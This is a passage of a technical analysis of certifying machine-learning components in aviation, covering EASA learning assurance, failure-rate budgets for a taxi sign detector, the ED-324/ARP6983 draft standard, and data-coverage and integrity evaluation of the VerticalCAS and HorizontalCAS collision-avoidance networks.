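Like the blade controller's certificate, approval of airborne software therefore relies on process evidence, the record of how engineers developed the software. Nobody has measured whether level A software fails less than once in a billion hours, so engineers and regulators infer that it is good enough from this record and from decades of service in which software developed this way has rarely caused accidents.

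A trained model's behaviour comes from its training, but reviewing the training code reveals little about what the model has learned. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, developers often fall back on evaluation with held-out data. The paper argues that this cannot be enough for an assurance case, because a test score does not distinguish a model that has learned a general rule from one that relies on a coincidence in the data. For example, a runway detector might have learned to look for mown grass, and it would pass every test at airports with mown grass. The paper proposes using mechanistic interpretability, which examines the model's internal computations. This could restore part of the insight that assessors get from reading code.

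### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has chosen to extend process evidence to training, an approach it calls learning assurance. Its *Concept Paper* (2024) on machine learning defines this as planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in the learning process, so that the system meets its requirements and offers sufficient guarantees of generalisation and robustness. Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops camera-based flight systems, worked on the concept with EASA and dates it to May 2020.

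EASA's version of the V-model has a second dip in the middle and so looks like a W, because engineers verify the model twice, once after training and again after they have installed it on the aircraft's hardware. For a camera that detects "No Entry" signs while an aircraft taxis, the steps would be roughly these:

1. Engineers state what the model must do and define its ODD, for example signs up to 85 metres away, by day, on a dry taxiway.
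2. They collect and label images, divide them into training, validation and test sets, and show that the images are complete and representative for the ODD.
3. They choose the type of model, the loss function and the training settings, record these choices and train the model.
4. They verify the trained model on data it has not seen, including disturbed images.
5. They convert the model for the aircraft's computer, which may involve rounding its weights to save memory.
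6. They verify the converted model on that computer, since rounding can change its answers.
7. They check the data and the learning process independently, and then confirm that the system meets the requirements from step 1.

In machine learning, data take over part of the role of the detailed design. An assessor traces a requirement to images instead of lines of code, and checks whether every condition in the ODD has images instead of whether every line has a test. Two research projects, ForMuLA on mathematical proof and MLEAP on generalisation, data and robustness, have looked for methods that could supply this evidence.

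Learning assurance makes omissions visible, such as a training set without any signs at dusk. Whether it also leads to low failure rates is unknown. The case for DO-178C rests partly on its service record, and learning assurance does not have one yet.

### From a failure budget to a requirement on a model

Step 1 requires a figure for how well the model must perform. Pai, of NASA's Ames Research Center, shows how to derive one for the sign detector. The system warns pilots who are about to taxi into a restricted area. Pilots are supposed to see the signs themselves, so the alert is only an extra layer of protection, and a failure of the alert counts as minor, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour.

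Pai divides this limit among the components using a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of component failures that could lead to the system failure. The detector's share is 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. An average flight passes two signs, so Pai halves this to get the highest acceptable probability that the detector fails to confirm a sign, 2 × 10⁻⁴, or 2 in 10,000.

Fault trees normally contain hardware failures with known rates, and a model that has stopped learning always gives the same answer to the same image. Pai justifies assigning it a failure probability by looking at the inputs. Different images arrive with different frequencies, so wrong answers have a frequency too:

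Pr(failure) = the sum of Pr(x) over all images x that the model gets wrong

Engineers accept from the start that a trained model will get some images wrong. A conventional program can have bugs too, but engineers try to remove every one they know of.

Next comes the link from signs to single images. At 30 knots, a pilot who takes 3 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 66 metres to stop. If the detector must see the sign from 85 metres, this leaves 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds. The detector examines 12 images in its detection window, and the software confirms a sign if it appears in at least 6 of them. The system therefore misses the sign when the model misses it in 7 or more images. If m is the model's miss rate per image and the misses are independent, the probability of this is

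Pr(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) mⁱ (1 − m)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The result equals the budget of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when m is about 0.124. Pai adds a margin and requires m to be at most 0.1, which brings the probability down to 5 × 10⁻⁵. So a model that misses one image in ten could serve in a system that must find 9,998 signs out of 10,000.

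The allowable miss rate depends on the formula used. An earlier study of the same system, by Dmitriev and colleagues, used a different approximation and allowed a miss rate of 0.19 with a threshold of 5 images. By Pai's formula, these values would lead to about four missed signs in 10,000, twice the budget.

Pai also calculates how many test images would be needed to measure the miss rate accurately enough. To keep the chance of an error larger than ε below δ, a standard bound called Hoeffding's inequality requires

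n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

independent images. With δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.012, half the gap between 0.124 and 0.1, the answer is 26,393.

The weak point, as with the ship's look-out camera, is the assumption that failures on different images are independent. Suppose the model fails only when the sun is low behind the sign, which happens on one approach in ten. It would meet the required failure rate of 0.1 per image but miss one sign in ten altogether, which is 500 times the allowed rate.

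Pai acknowledges that the assumption is false for real image sequences, but says it serves only to set the requirements, which engineers must then verify with realistic, correlated images. This is fair, but it means that the 26,393 images cannot replace tests of complete approaches. By the 3/p rule, engineers would need about 15,000 independent approaches without a missed sign. If the failure were major, the budget would be a hundred times smaller. The tolerable miss rate per image would then fall only from 12.4% to about 6%, but the number of approaches needed would rise to 1.5 million.

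The calculation also leaves out false alarms, and Pai says the requirements are more optimistic than they should be as a result.

### Rules in Europe, Britain and the United States

EASA is turning its guidance into regulation. On 10 November 2025 it published a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to EASA's web page for the proposal, these respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. They cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics in general terms. EASA plans a second proposal to apply this framework to individual areas of aviation. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that it was due in 2026. Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. In September EASA had not yet responded to them or published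 the second proposal.

The first proposal applies to systems that assist people or cooperate with them. In a conference paper, EASA (2026) describes the scale on which this scope is based. Level 0 AI gathers and analyses information without being linked to decisions, Level 1 assists people, Level 2 acts under human oversight, and Level 3 operates with little or no human intervention in real time. These levels are separate from the DALs. The sign alert is Level 1 because the pilot decides what to do, however serious a missed alert would be. In June 2026 the agency published a draft third issue of its concept paper, which EASA (2026) says also covers Level 3, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and symbolic AI.

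Britain has a special condition on machine learning. Aviation authorities use special conditions when a product has a novel feature that the existing airworthiness rules do not address. A special condition adds requirements to that product's certification, so the authority does not have to wait for a general rule.

The American regulator, the FAA, also prefers to work from individual cases. Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* quotes one speaker who said the FAA wants industry "to help teach the regulator through incremental certification". This lets the first applicants start before the rules are complete, but they must also help work out what evidence is sufficient.

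### The draft standard ED-324/ARP6983

Regulations usually leave engineering detail to industry standards. A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, an engineering association, has been working since 2019 on a standard for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic control. The standard is numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States.

The committee introduces a unit called the machine learning constituent. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, defines it as a bounded set of one or more models and the data processing they need to run, treated as a single entity for assurance. For the sign detector, the constituent would include the neural network, the software that prepares the camera images and, in Pai's view, the rule that counts hits in 12 images. This boundary matters because the network's result for one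 image means little until the counting rule has processed it. The constituent's requirements come from conventional safety assessment, and existing standards still apply to the rest of the aircraft.

The first issue will cover only models that learn from labelled examples (supervised learning) and do not continue learning in service. It also covers nothing above DAL C, or the equivalent levels for air traffic systems. It does not address information security or human factors.

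Two statements in the presentation are hard to reconcile. The first is that a deployed model is software and is "either correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified". The second is that safety in machine learning means meeting performance thresholds and accepting errors. Perhaps the committee means that a model is correct if it meets its threshold. In that case, "correct" no longer has its usual meaning in software certification, and the safety argument depends mostly on the threshold.

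Publication of ED-324 has been delayed repeatedly. EUROCAE's earlier target was 31 December 2025. SAE's first ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and by August SAE International and EUROCAE were aiming for June 2026, after a second ballot in March. In early December 2026 EUROCAE still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026 and a working group meeting on 7 December. Supporting information and worked use cases are due in mid-2027, so the first users may have to apply the standard without examples.

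### Should machine learning stop at DAL C?

The committee's stated reason for the ceiling is caution about a new technology, but the testing table above suggests another reason. At level C, a fleet of 100 aircraft could collect enough failure-free hours in about a year, for instance by running the model without letting it influence the flight. This direct evidence could make up for weaknesses in the process evidence. At level B, the same fleet would need a century, so regulators would have to rely almost entirely on learning assurance before anyone knows how well it works.

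Butler and Finelli showed that engineers cannot verify a failure rate of one in a billion hours by observation, so for critical functions they have to examine the implementation. A speaker quoted by Autonomy Global would instead judge a feature by what it does and how it affects safety, however it is built. This is persuasive for minor functions, but for critical ones it overlooks Butler and Finelli's result.

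A better objection is that the ceiling treats all models alike. For a small network with a few numerical inputs, engineers can prove that some properties hold for every input in a given range, which they cannot do for a large network that interprets camera images. Level A assessors already accept this kind of evidence for conventional software, and it does not depend on billions of test hours.

The ceiling may also lead to some deaths. Daedalean once planned to upgrade its landing system to DAL B so that it could land an aircraft by itself in an emergency. If the only pilot on board has lost consciousness, even a system that fails one time in a hundred is far better than none. But the same system could engage by mistake on a normal flight, and that failure would need a much stricter limit.

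DAL C is not a consistent limit on harm either. For small single-engine aircraft, a 2011 FAA circular on system safety assigned level C even to functions whose failure would be catastrophic, because these aircraft carry fewer people and already have a higher accident rate. In large aircraft, established practice allows engineers to combine a level A component with an independent level C one in a critical function. A machine-learning model might therefore contribute to such a function if conventional software could detect and override its errors, but regulators have not yet decided whether to accept this.

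The ceiling seems sensible for camera-based networks in a first edition of the standard, but hard to justify for small networks with provable properties. It limits what the standard covers, but an applicant could still propose another method to the authority.

### What regulators have approved

As of October 2025, no safety-critical AI had been certified for civil aviation, according to AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots. The leading candidate was Daedalean's traffic detection, which uses cameras to find other aircraft and alert the pilot. AIN's *Situational intelligence certifiable AI empowering pilots* (2025) describes two versions, PilotEye for aeroplanes and Ailumina Vista for helicopters, both intended for DAL C and under review by the FAA and EASA at the same time. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, names runway-overrun warning systems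 as another likely early approval.

Approval has taken Daedalean longer than it planned. The company applied for approval of its traffic detection in December 2021. In April 2022 the FAA and EASA each issued the type of document they use to settle how a novel feature can comply with the rules. In an old roadmap, Daedalean planned to get approval at DAL C in 2023 and to upgrade its landing system to DAL B in 2024. In mid-2025 it was still working on the DAL C approval.

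## Data coverage evaluation of a collision-avoidance network

Airliners carry a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously close. The widely used version is TCAS II. Its successor, ACAS X, looks up its advice in large tables of numbers, and researchers have trained neural networks to reproduce such tables in far less memory. Evaluating the data coverage of these networks depends on many debatable choices, even though they are about the easiest case, with only a few numerical inputs and a table that supplies the right answer.

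### VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS

*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) presented two simplified research versions of ACAS X because some ACAS X tables were not public at the time. VerticalCAS gives the pilot instructions to climb or descend, and HorizontalCAS gives instructions to turn. Both are designed to prevent a near mid-air collision, in which another aircraft, called the intruder, comes within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally.

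| | VerticalCAS | HorizontalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Intruder's relative altitude (±8,000 ft); vertical rate of each aircraft (±6,000 ft/min); time until horizontal separation is lost (0 to 40 s); previous advisory | Distance to the intruder (up to 50,000 ft), its bearing and its relative heading; speed of each aircraft (fixed); time until vertical separation is lost (0 to 80 s); previous advisory |
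| Outputs | Scores for 9 advisories: clear of conflict, do not climb, do not descend, and climbs or descents of various strengths | Scores for 5 advisories: clear of conflict, and weak or strong turns to the left or right |
| Networks | 9, one for each previous advisory | 40, one for each previous advisory at each of 8 times |
| Memory, table to networks | 1.22 GB to 103 KB | 40.6 MB to 442 KB |
| Advisories that match the table | 94.9% | 97.9% |

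Once a second, the system issues the advisory with the highest score. To build the VerticalCAS table, Julian and Kochenderfer divided all possible encounters into 36.4 million states and calculated each advisory's score in each state from its immediate penalty and the states it could lead to a second later. The penalties are for near collisions, needless alerts and reversals of earlier advice.

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) estimate in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that covering the full operating range of ACAS Xu, the real system for drones, would take about 1.2 billion similarly spaced states per network, compared with 53,792 for a HorizontalCAS network.

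EASA's learning assurance requires data to be complete and representative but does not specify how to measure either property. Data are complete if they include every relevant combination of operating conditions, and representative if those conditions occur in the proportions expected in use. In 2026, a group at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) proposed a method for measuring each property and tried both methods on collision-avoidance networks.

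### Completeness: counting the combinations

*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the data are complete by dividing the range of each input into bins. Each combination of one bin from every input is a cell. Engineers remove the cells that cannot matter for safety, and the data are complete only if every remaining cell contains at least one data point from a simulated encounter.

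For VerticalCAS the group chose narrower ranges than the original ones:

| Input | Range | Bin width | Bins | Bins after simplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | ±1,500 ft | 30 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical rate | ±3,200 ft/min | 200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Intruder's vertical rate | ±3,200 ft/min | 200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 1 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advisory | 9 values | – | 9 | 1 |

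The altitude bins are slightly smaller than the height of an Airbus A320. Multiplying the bin counts gives 100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000 cells. In the simulations the intruder always flies level, so its vertical rate needs only one bin. The group also merges the nine previous advisories into one bin, because they do not describe the positions of the aircraft. This leaves 100 × 32 × 60 = 192,000 cells.

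Two rules then remove cells from which the group expects no collision. One is an altitude limit. If the intruder flies level and the pilot's own aircraft climbs or descends at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, or 53.3 feet per second, the gap between them can shrink by at most 53.3τ feet in τ seconds. A near collision requires a final gap of 100 feet or less, so the largest gap that matters is

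h_max(τ) = 100 + 53.3τ feet, up to the 1,500 feet at which the range ends.

With 10 seconds left, the limit is 633 feet, so an intruder 900 feet higher is out of reach and the cell can be removed. With about 26 seconds or more left, the limit exceeds 1,500 feet and no cells are removed.

The other rule removes cells in which the aircraft are moving apart, with the pilot's aircraft either below the intruder and descending or above it and climbing. This halves the number of cells to 96,000. Applying the altitude limit to the midpoints of the remaining bins removes another 19,584 cells and leaves 76,416, the published total.

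The group had 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations. The data reach 6,455 of the 192,000 cells (3.36%), but only 2,001 of the 76,416 left after the rules are applied (2.62%). The other 4,454 cells with data are among those the rules removed, probably because an aircraft that follows the system's advice ends up moving away from the intruder. Nobody had designed the simulations for coverage, so the low figure is not evidence against the networks. The useful result is a list of 74,415 empty cells, which engineers can turn into new scenarios. Filling them would take fewer than 74,415 simulations, because an encounter passes through at least one cell per second.

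### Which cells the proof removes

Stefani and colleagues claim too much when they say that their method preserves all safety-relevant combinations, because only part of the reduction rests on a proof.

The proof of the altitude limit holds as long as the intruder flies level. Under the paper's formula, the limit at 10 seconds rises from 633 to 1,167 feet if the intruder can also climb or descend at 3,200 feet per minute. If both aircraft could climb or descend at 6,000 feet per minute, the original VerticalCAS maximum, the limit would be 2,100 feet.

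The rule about aircraft moving apart assumes they will keep doing so, but the network's advice can change that. Suppose a pilot is 200 feet below an intruder in level flight and descending at 500 feet per minute, 11 seconds before the two meet. This is safe unless the network wrongly advises a climb at 1,500 feet per minute. At the gentlest acceleration that Julian and Kochenderfer assume for this advisory, the pilot's aircraft would take 4 seconds to reach that rate and would be within 10 feet of the intruder's altitude when they meet. The rule removes this cell even though an error there would be dangerous. The altitude limit does allow for the pilot's aircraft heading towards the intruder. On its own, it would leave 152,832 cells, a reduction of 20% instead of the published 60%.

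The largest reduction in the number of cells comes from two choices made before either rule applies. Fixing the intruder's vertical rate and merging the previous advisories together divide the number by 288. Fixing the vertical rate is reasonable if the claim covers only level intruders, but that claim would be too narrow for a real system. Merging the advisories is harder to defend, because VerticalCAS has a separate network for each previous advisory. A cell may therefore count as covered when only one of the nine networks has been tested there. Errors can also depend on the previous advisory. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) reports a vertical network that unsafely advised a descent after advising a climb.

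Engineers could read the code of the spoiler controller in the previous section, so they needed only four tests for eight combinations. They can't reduce the number of tests for a network in this way. Pairwise coverage needs fewer data points than covering every cell, since it only requires every pair of bins from two different inputs to occur together at least once. For the simplified VerticalCAS ranges, this takes at least 6,000 data points instead of 192,000. But whether two aircraft are about to collide depends on altitude, vertical rate and time together, so pairwise coverage would leave most of the dangerous combinations untested.

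### Representativeness: comparing the proportions

A complete data set could contain one encounter at low altitude difference for every thousand at high difference, or the reverse. To judge the proportions, engineers need a target distribution, which is the share of data each bin should contain. In *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) rank its possible sources in order of preference: real-world data, data from representative simulations, a physically motivated assumption, and expert knowledge or standards. If none of these is available, the engineers flag the input as undefined.

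Without suitable flight data, the group relied on assumptions about the target distributions. Time to closest approach decreases steadily, so regular sampling should fill its bins evenly, and its target distribution is therefore uniform. The group assumed normal distributions for relative altitude and own vertical rate.

One measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If bin i should contain a share pᵢ of the data and actually contains qᵢ, then

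D = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ).

The result is zero if the shares match and grows when the data underrepresent bins that have large target shares. Suppose the intruder should be above the pilot's aircraft in half of all encounters but is above it in 80% of the data. Then D = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.22.

An empty bin would make D infinite, so the group gives every empty bin a share of one in a million. The choice of share affects the total. An empty bin that should hold 1% of the data adds 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.000001) = 0.09, but would add 0.16 with a share of one in a billion.

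The relative altitude data score D = 1.04, which the group rates "Fail", even though they span 93% of the ±2,800-foot range and fill 89.65% of the bins. (With the stated 100 bins, the percentage filled should be a whole number.) Most of the data lie within 500 feet of the intruder's altitude, whereas the target has a good share of encounters further out, up to about 2,000 feet. A check for empty bins would miss most of this shortfall, because most of the underrepresented bins contain some data.

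The rating does not show whether the problem is in the data or the target. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that real encounters concentrate at small altitude differences, so the assumed bell curve may be too wide. Operational flight data could settle this.

### Why the chi-squared test fails on large samples

The chi-squared test is the textbook way to compare data with a target, and the ForMuLA project had used it for learning assurance. With n data points it calculates

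χ² = Σ (n qᵢ − n pᵢ)² / (n pᵢ) = n Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)² / pᵢ

and rejects the match if χ² is larger than chance would plausibly produce. The factor n causes the trouble. Suppose two bins should each hold 50% of the data and actually hold 50.1% and 49.9%. With 10,000 rows, χ² is 0.04, far below the usual rejection threshold of 3.84. With 1.97 million rows the same shares give 7.9, and the test rejects a difference that no engineer would care about. In the DLR data it rejected even the time to closest approach, whose distribution is almost perfectly flat.

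The test also assumes independent data points, and successive rows from one encounter are no more independent than the sign detector's successive camera images.

The group therefore uses Cramér's V, which removes the sample size: V = √(χ²/n). It sets its own rating bands for both measures:

| Rating | KL divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.05 | Below 0.10 |
| Good | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.20 |
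| Moderate | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.30 |
| Poor | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.40 |
| Fail | 0.50 or more | 0.40 or more |

An input passes if every bin contains data and both ratings are "Good" or better. EASA gives no thresholds, and Stefani and colleagues describe theirs as guidance adapted from the statistical literature.

The two sets of bands are inconsistent. For small differences, D is roughly V²/2, so a V of 0.40, where "Fail" begins, corresponds to a D of about 0.08, which is rated "Good". In the example where 80% of intruders are above the aircraft, D is 0.22 ("Moderate") and V is 0.6 ("Fail"). V should therefore usually be the stricter measure, but in the published results it is the more lenient one.

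### The published values of Cramér's V look too small

For relative altitude the paper reports a V of 0.168, rated "Good", next to the KL divergence of 1.04. The paper's formula makes this value implausible. Written out, it is

V = √( Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)² / pᵢ ).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and because the target shares add up to 1,

Σ |qᵢ − pᵢ| = Σ √pᵢ × |qᵢ − pᵢ| / √pᵢ ≤ √(Σ pᵢ) × V = V.

So V is at least the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions. If V is 0.168, moving 8.4% of the data to other bins would be enough to match the target. This does not fit the paper's description of data crowded around zero and a target spread across the whole range. For example, if 90% of the data but only 40% of the target lay within 500 feet, the differences would add up to at least 1, so V would be at least 1.

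The paper's discussion attributes the gap between the two measures to empty bins, which inflate the KL divergence, but this does not explain the small value. An empty bin also adds its whole target share to V², so a V of 0.168 means that empty bins should have held at most 2.8% of the data. Even with the one-in-a-million rule, such bins would add less than 0.3 to the KL divergence.

A possible cause is an extra division by the degrees of freedom. According to the discussion, V is normalised by the sample size and the degrees of freedom, whereas the formula divides by the sample size alone. With 100 bins there are 99 degrees of freedom, so the extra division would make V smaller by a factor of √99, or about 10. The last column below reverses this division.

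| Input | Bins with data | KL divergence | V as published | V without the extra division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerticalCAS: relative altitude | 89.65% | 1.0382 | 0.1682 | 1.67 |
| VerticalCAS: own vertical rate | 64.35% | 1.5507 | 0.2357 | 2.35 |
| VerticalCAS: time | 100% | 0.0002 | 0.0013 | 0.013 |
| HorizontalCAS: distance | 100% | 0.0236 | 0.0212 | 0.21 |
| HorizontalCAS: bearing | 99.41% | 1.1164 | 0.2782 | 2.77 |
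| HorizontalCAS: relative heading | 95.29% | 1.1599 | 0.5563 | 5.54 |
| HorizontalCAS: intruder's speed (20 bins) | 100% | 0.0444 | 0.0202 | 0.088 |
| HorizontalCAS: time | 100% | 0.0019 | 0.0060 | 0.060 |

Where differences are small, the relation D ≈ V²/2 can be used as a check. It gives a V of 0.22 for the HorizontalCAS distance and 0.06 for the HorizontalCAS time, both close to the last column. The fit is worse for the other two inputs, with 0.30 instead of 0.088 for the intruder's speed and 0.02 instead of 0.013 for the VerticalCAS time. An extra division is therefore a likely but uncertain explanation.

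If it is correct, relative altitude, own vertical rate, bearing and heading fail on both measures, and the distance to the intruder drops from "Excellent" to "Moderate". The paper argues for using the two measures together because each detects what the other misses, and that argument would lose most of its support. The finding about relative altitude would still hold, since the KL divergence shows the mismatch without V.

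### What full coverage would leave open

The representativeness check tests one input at a time, so it can miss errors in how often conditions occur together. Suppose two conditions, such as "intruder above" and "own aircraft climbing", should each hold in half of encounters, independently of each other. Each of the four combinations should then make up 25% of the data. A data set with both conditions in 49.9% of encounters, neither in 49.9%, and each one alone in 0.1% has the right share of each condition and includes every combination. It would pass both of the group's checks, although two of the combinations are 250 times too rare.

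Stefani and colleagues check representativeness before completeness, arguing that adding data to correct the proportions would invalidate an earlier completeness check. The opposite order seems more sensible, because covered cells stay covered when engineers add data, while filling an empty cell changes the proportions.

The coverage percentage depends on the chosen range of relative altitudes, because the same data would cover a smaller share of a wider range. The completeness paper uses relative altitudes up to 1,500 feet, the representativeness paper up to 2,800 feet and the original VerticalCAS up to 8,000 feet. The group says it wanted to demonstrate a process, not obtain exact figures, but an applicant for certification would have to justify the range for the percentage to be meaningful.

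A cell counts as covered once it contains a single data point, even if the network gives the wrong advisory there. The correct advisory may also change from climb to descend within a cell. Christensen and colleagues trained new networks on every point of the VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS tables, which left no gaps at the tables' resolution, and then checked every point. The HorizontalCAS networks gave the table's advisory at 99.65% of the points. The VerticalCAS networks did so at 97.77%, which still left about 810,000 points with the wrong advisory.

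Each layer of the network turns its inputs into a new set of numbers. Two encounters that are far apart in altitude and time may produce almost the same numbers, and two neighbouring encounters may produce very different ones. Evenly spread inputs can therefore test some of the network's learned distinctions many times and others hardly at all. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge this and regard coverage as necessary but not sufficient for safety.

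### Boundaries drawn from the data

Binning requires engineers to choose the ranges beforehand, while geometric and density-based methods start from the data. The simplest geometric method draws the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that encloses all the data points. The hull is easy to compute for a few input variables, but the method counts empty regions inside it as covered.

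Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, use density. They place a smooth bump on each data point. With a single input, the bump has the height

αᵢ(x) = exp(−d² / 2s²)

at a distance d from the data point, where s is the width of the bump. The overall score at x is

α(x) = 1 − Π (1 − αᵢ(x)),

so two nearby points that each contribute 0.5 give 0.75. A condition belongs to the ODD if its score exceeds a threshold, which the group sets so that the ODD wrongly excludes at most a chosen share of valid conditions, such as 10%.

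In one trial, the group removed a region from the VerticalCAS data and tested whether each method could detect the gap. The convex hull method wrongly accepted 54.7% of the points in the missing region, compared with 4.2% for the density method. After the group marked the region's points as outside the operational design domain (ODD), the density method's share fell to 0.55%.

In another trial with 622,110 VerticalCAS data points, over 99% of the conditions that the method accepted belonged to the known ODD. At the 10% setting, however, it accepted only 59% of the test conditions in the ODD, because the recorded flights did not cover large parts of the range. The 10% limit applies to conditions like those in the recordings.

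If an ODD is drawn around the data, the data cover it almost by definition. An applicant can therefore use the method to find out which claim the data would support, but not to check whether they support the claim that the system works up to 8,000 feet. The method can also raise an alarm in service when conditions fall outside the range of the data. It does not distinguish safe conditions from dangerous ones, so any dangerous conditions in the recordings end up inside the ODD unless someone marks them as excluded. The group sees the method as a supplement to expert judgement.

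### Images need labels first

Neither bins nor distances work well on raw images. Even a 100-by-100-pixel image in pure black and white has 2^10,000 possible forms, and two photographs of the same ship may differ in every pixel. Engineers first have to label each image with conditions such as light, weather and type of object, and then measure how well the data cover those labels. The same work is needed for images from a ship's look-out camera when DNV's tool is used to check whether data represent the critical scenarios.

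Labels add a new source of error, because the evaluation can find gaps only in conditions that someone thought to label. Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025) met this problem in *What Did I Learn?*, which used NuPlan, a collection of driving data. They turned 72,480 scenes from Boston and 179,144 from Singapore into knowledge graphs, which record objects and their relations, for example that a car is on a lane that leads to a crossing. They then searched the graphs for nine patterns. The car was on a straight road in 116,838 of the Singapore scenes and on a roundabout in 287, so a developer can see that a model trained on those scenes has had little data on roundabouts. None of the patterns applied in 2% of the Boston scenes and 3% of the Singapore scenes, including one in which the car seemed to be in a car park.

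Braat and colleagues also tested whether coverage predicts performance, which evaluations of this kind seldom do. They trained a model on the Singapore data to plan a car's path and tested it in Boston. They gave each Boston scene a score that rose with the number of similar scenes in the training data and fell with the scene's complexity. The correlation between this score and the planner's errors was about −0.1, which has the expected sign and is statistically significant, but the score accounts for only about 1% of the variation in errors. The planner sometimes did well in unfamiliar scenes, and the nine patterns may leave out much of what makes a scene difficult. A correlation this weak gives a safety argument little support, although finer labels might strengthen it.

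Counting scenes also does not show how often each kind will occur in use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a model that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, and a tester with the opposite mix measures 86%. In Germany, where there are about four cats to every three dogs, the true accuracy is 90.7%. Both test sets would pass a completeness check because both contain cats and dogs.

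Wiesbrock's remedy starts from an ontology, a structured description of the things that can occur in the ODD, their properties and their relations. For an automatic train, these things include tracks, signals and weather. The ontology sorts all situations into classes, and each class receives a probability. Asking experts for the probability of every combination of properties would be impractical, so they state only how common each property is by itself and how the properties depend on each other. An algorithm then calculates the probabilities of the combinations. This accounts for the joint proportions that the DLR check leaves out.

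The probabilities also ease the conflict between completeness and representativeness. Engineers can test rare classes as often as they like and then weight the results by how common each class is. With weights of 4/7 for cats and 3/7 for dogs, both testers would have calculated 90.7%.

Unlike the density method, the ontology can include conditions that nobody has recorded yet, and it works for images. But it takes much more expert labour, and its probabilities may be wrong. The density method needs numerical inputs for which distance is meaningful, as in VerticalCAS.

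It is also unclear how fine the classes should be. Wiesbrock would keep dividing them until the model's failure rate is the same throughout each class. If a model misses black cats more often than white ones, "cat" is too coarse. But engineers can detect such differences only by testing the model, so they cannot complete this kind of coverage evaluation from the data alone.

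## Integrity evaluation of the same network

A collision-avoidance network trained on complete and representative data can still give wrong advice, so integrity evaluation checks the advice itself. Engineers can test the network on data they kept out of training, gradually degrade its inputs, or prove that it never makes certain mistakes. Proof is the strongest of these methods because it covers every input in a stated region. Engineers must also check that the network on the aircraft is the one they evaluated, because otherwise the other evidence may not apply to it.

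### Tests on held-out data

Suppose engineers draw 10,000 random encounters that a HorizontalCAS network did not see in training. They work out the correct advisory for each by interpolating between the scores in the table, and find that the network agrees in 9,790 cases, or 97.9%. Another sample would have given a slightly different figure. The usual 95% confidence interval for a share p measured on n independent cases is

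p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.979 ± 1.96 √(0.979 × 0.021 / 10,000) = 0.979 ± 0.003,

so the true rate of agreement probably lies between 97.6% and 98.2%. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many encounters. As with the blade machine's camera, the result holds only if the test cases resemble those in use.

The 210 disagreements might all be cases where the network advises a weak turn and the table a strong one, or they might include cases where the network advises "clear of conflict" a few seconds before a collision, so engineers need to count dangerous errors separately. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) mention in *Reluplex* that earlier certification work on collision avoidance simulated 1.5 million encounters. By the 3/p rule, that many encounters without a failure would show a failure rate below about 2 in a million, which is still far above the strictest limits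 in aviation.

The conventional counterpart is testing against requirements. Besides the difference in tolerance for known errors, a conventional test remains useful when engineers rerun it after every change. But once they have retrained a network because of its errors on a held-out set, that set has influenced the network and they need a new one.

### Degrading the inputs in steps

Sensors are never exact, so engineers also test with inputs that are slightly wrong. They might shift the intruder's reported position by 100 feet, then 200, then 400, and record how often the network gives a dangerous advisory at each step. They can then compare the error at which performance becomes unacceptable with the accuracy of the sensors. DNV's image tool does the same with blur and noise.

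Near the boundary between "clear of conflict" and "weak left", a wrong position would also change the lookup table's advice, so a changed advisory does not necessarily indicate a flaw in the network. A fair evaluation compares the network with the table on the same faulty inputs.

In slides on neural networks, Collins Aerospace (2023) likens this kind of test to the robustness test cases of DO-178C, which feed abnormal inputs to airborne software. Abnormal inputs to conventional software are often outside the permitted range, and programmers write code to catch them. The two kinds of test are only partly alike, because a network can also fail after a small change to a normal input, and no line of code shows where this happens.

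### A safety property for ACAS Xu

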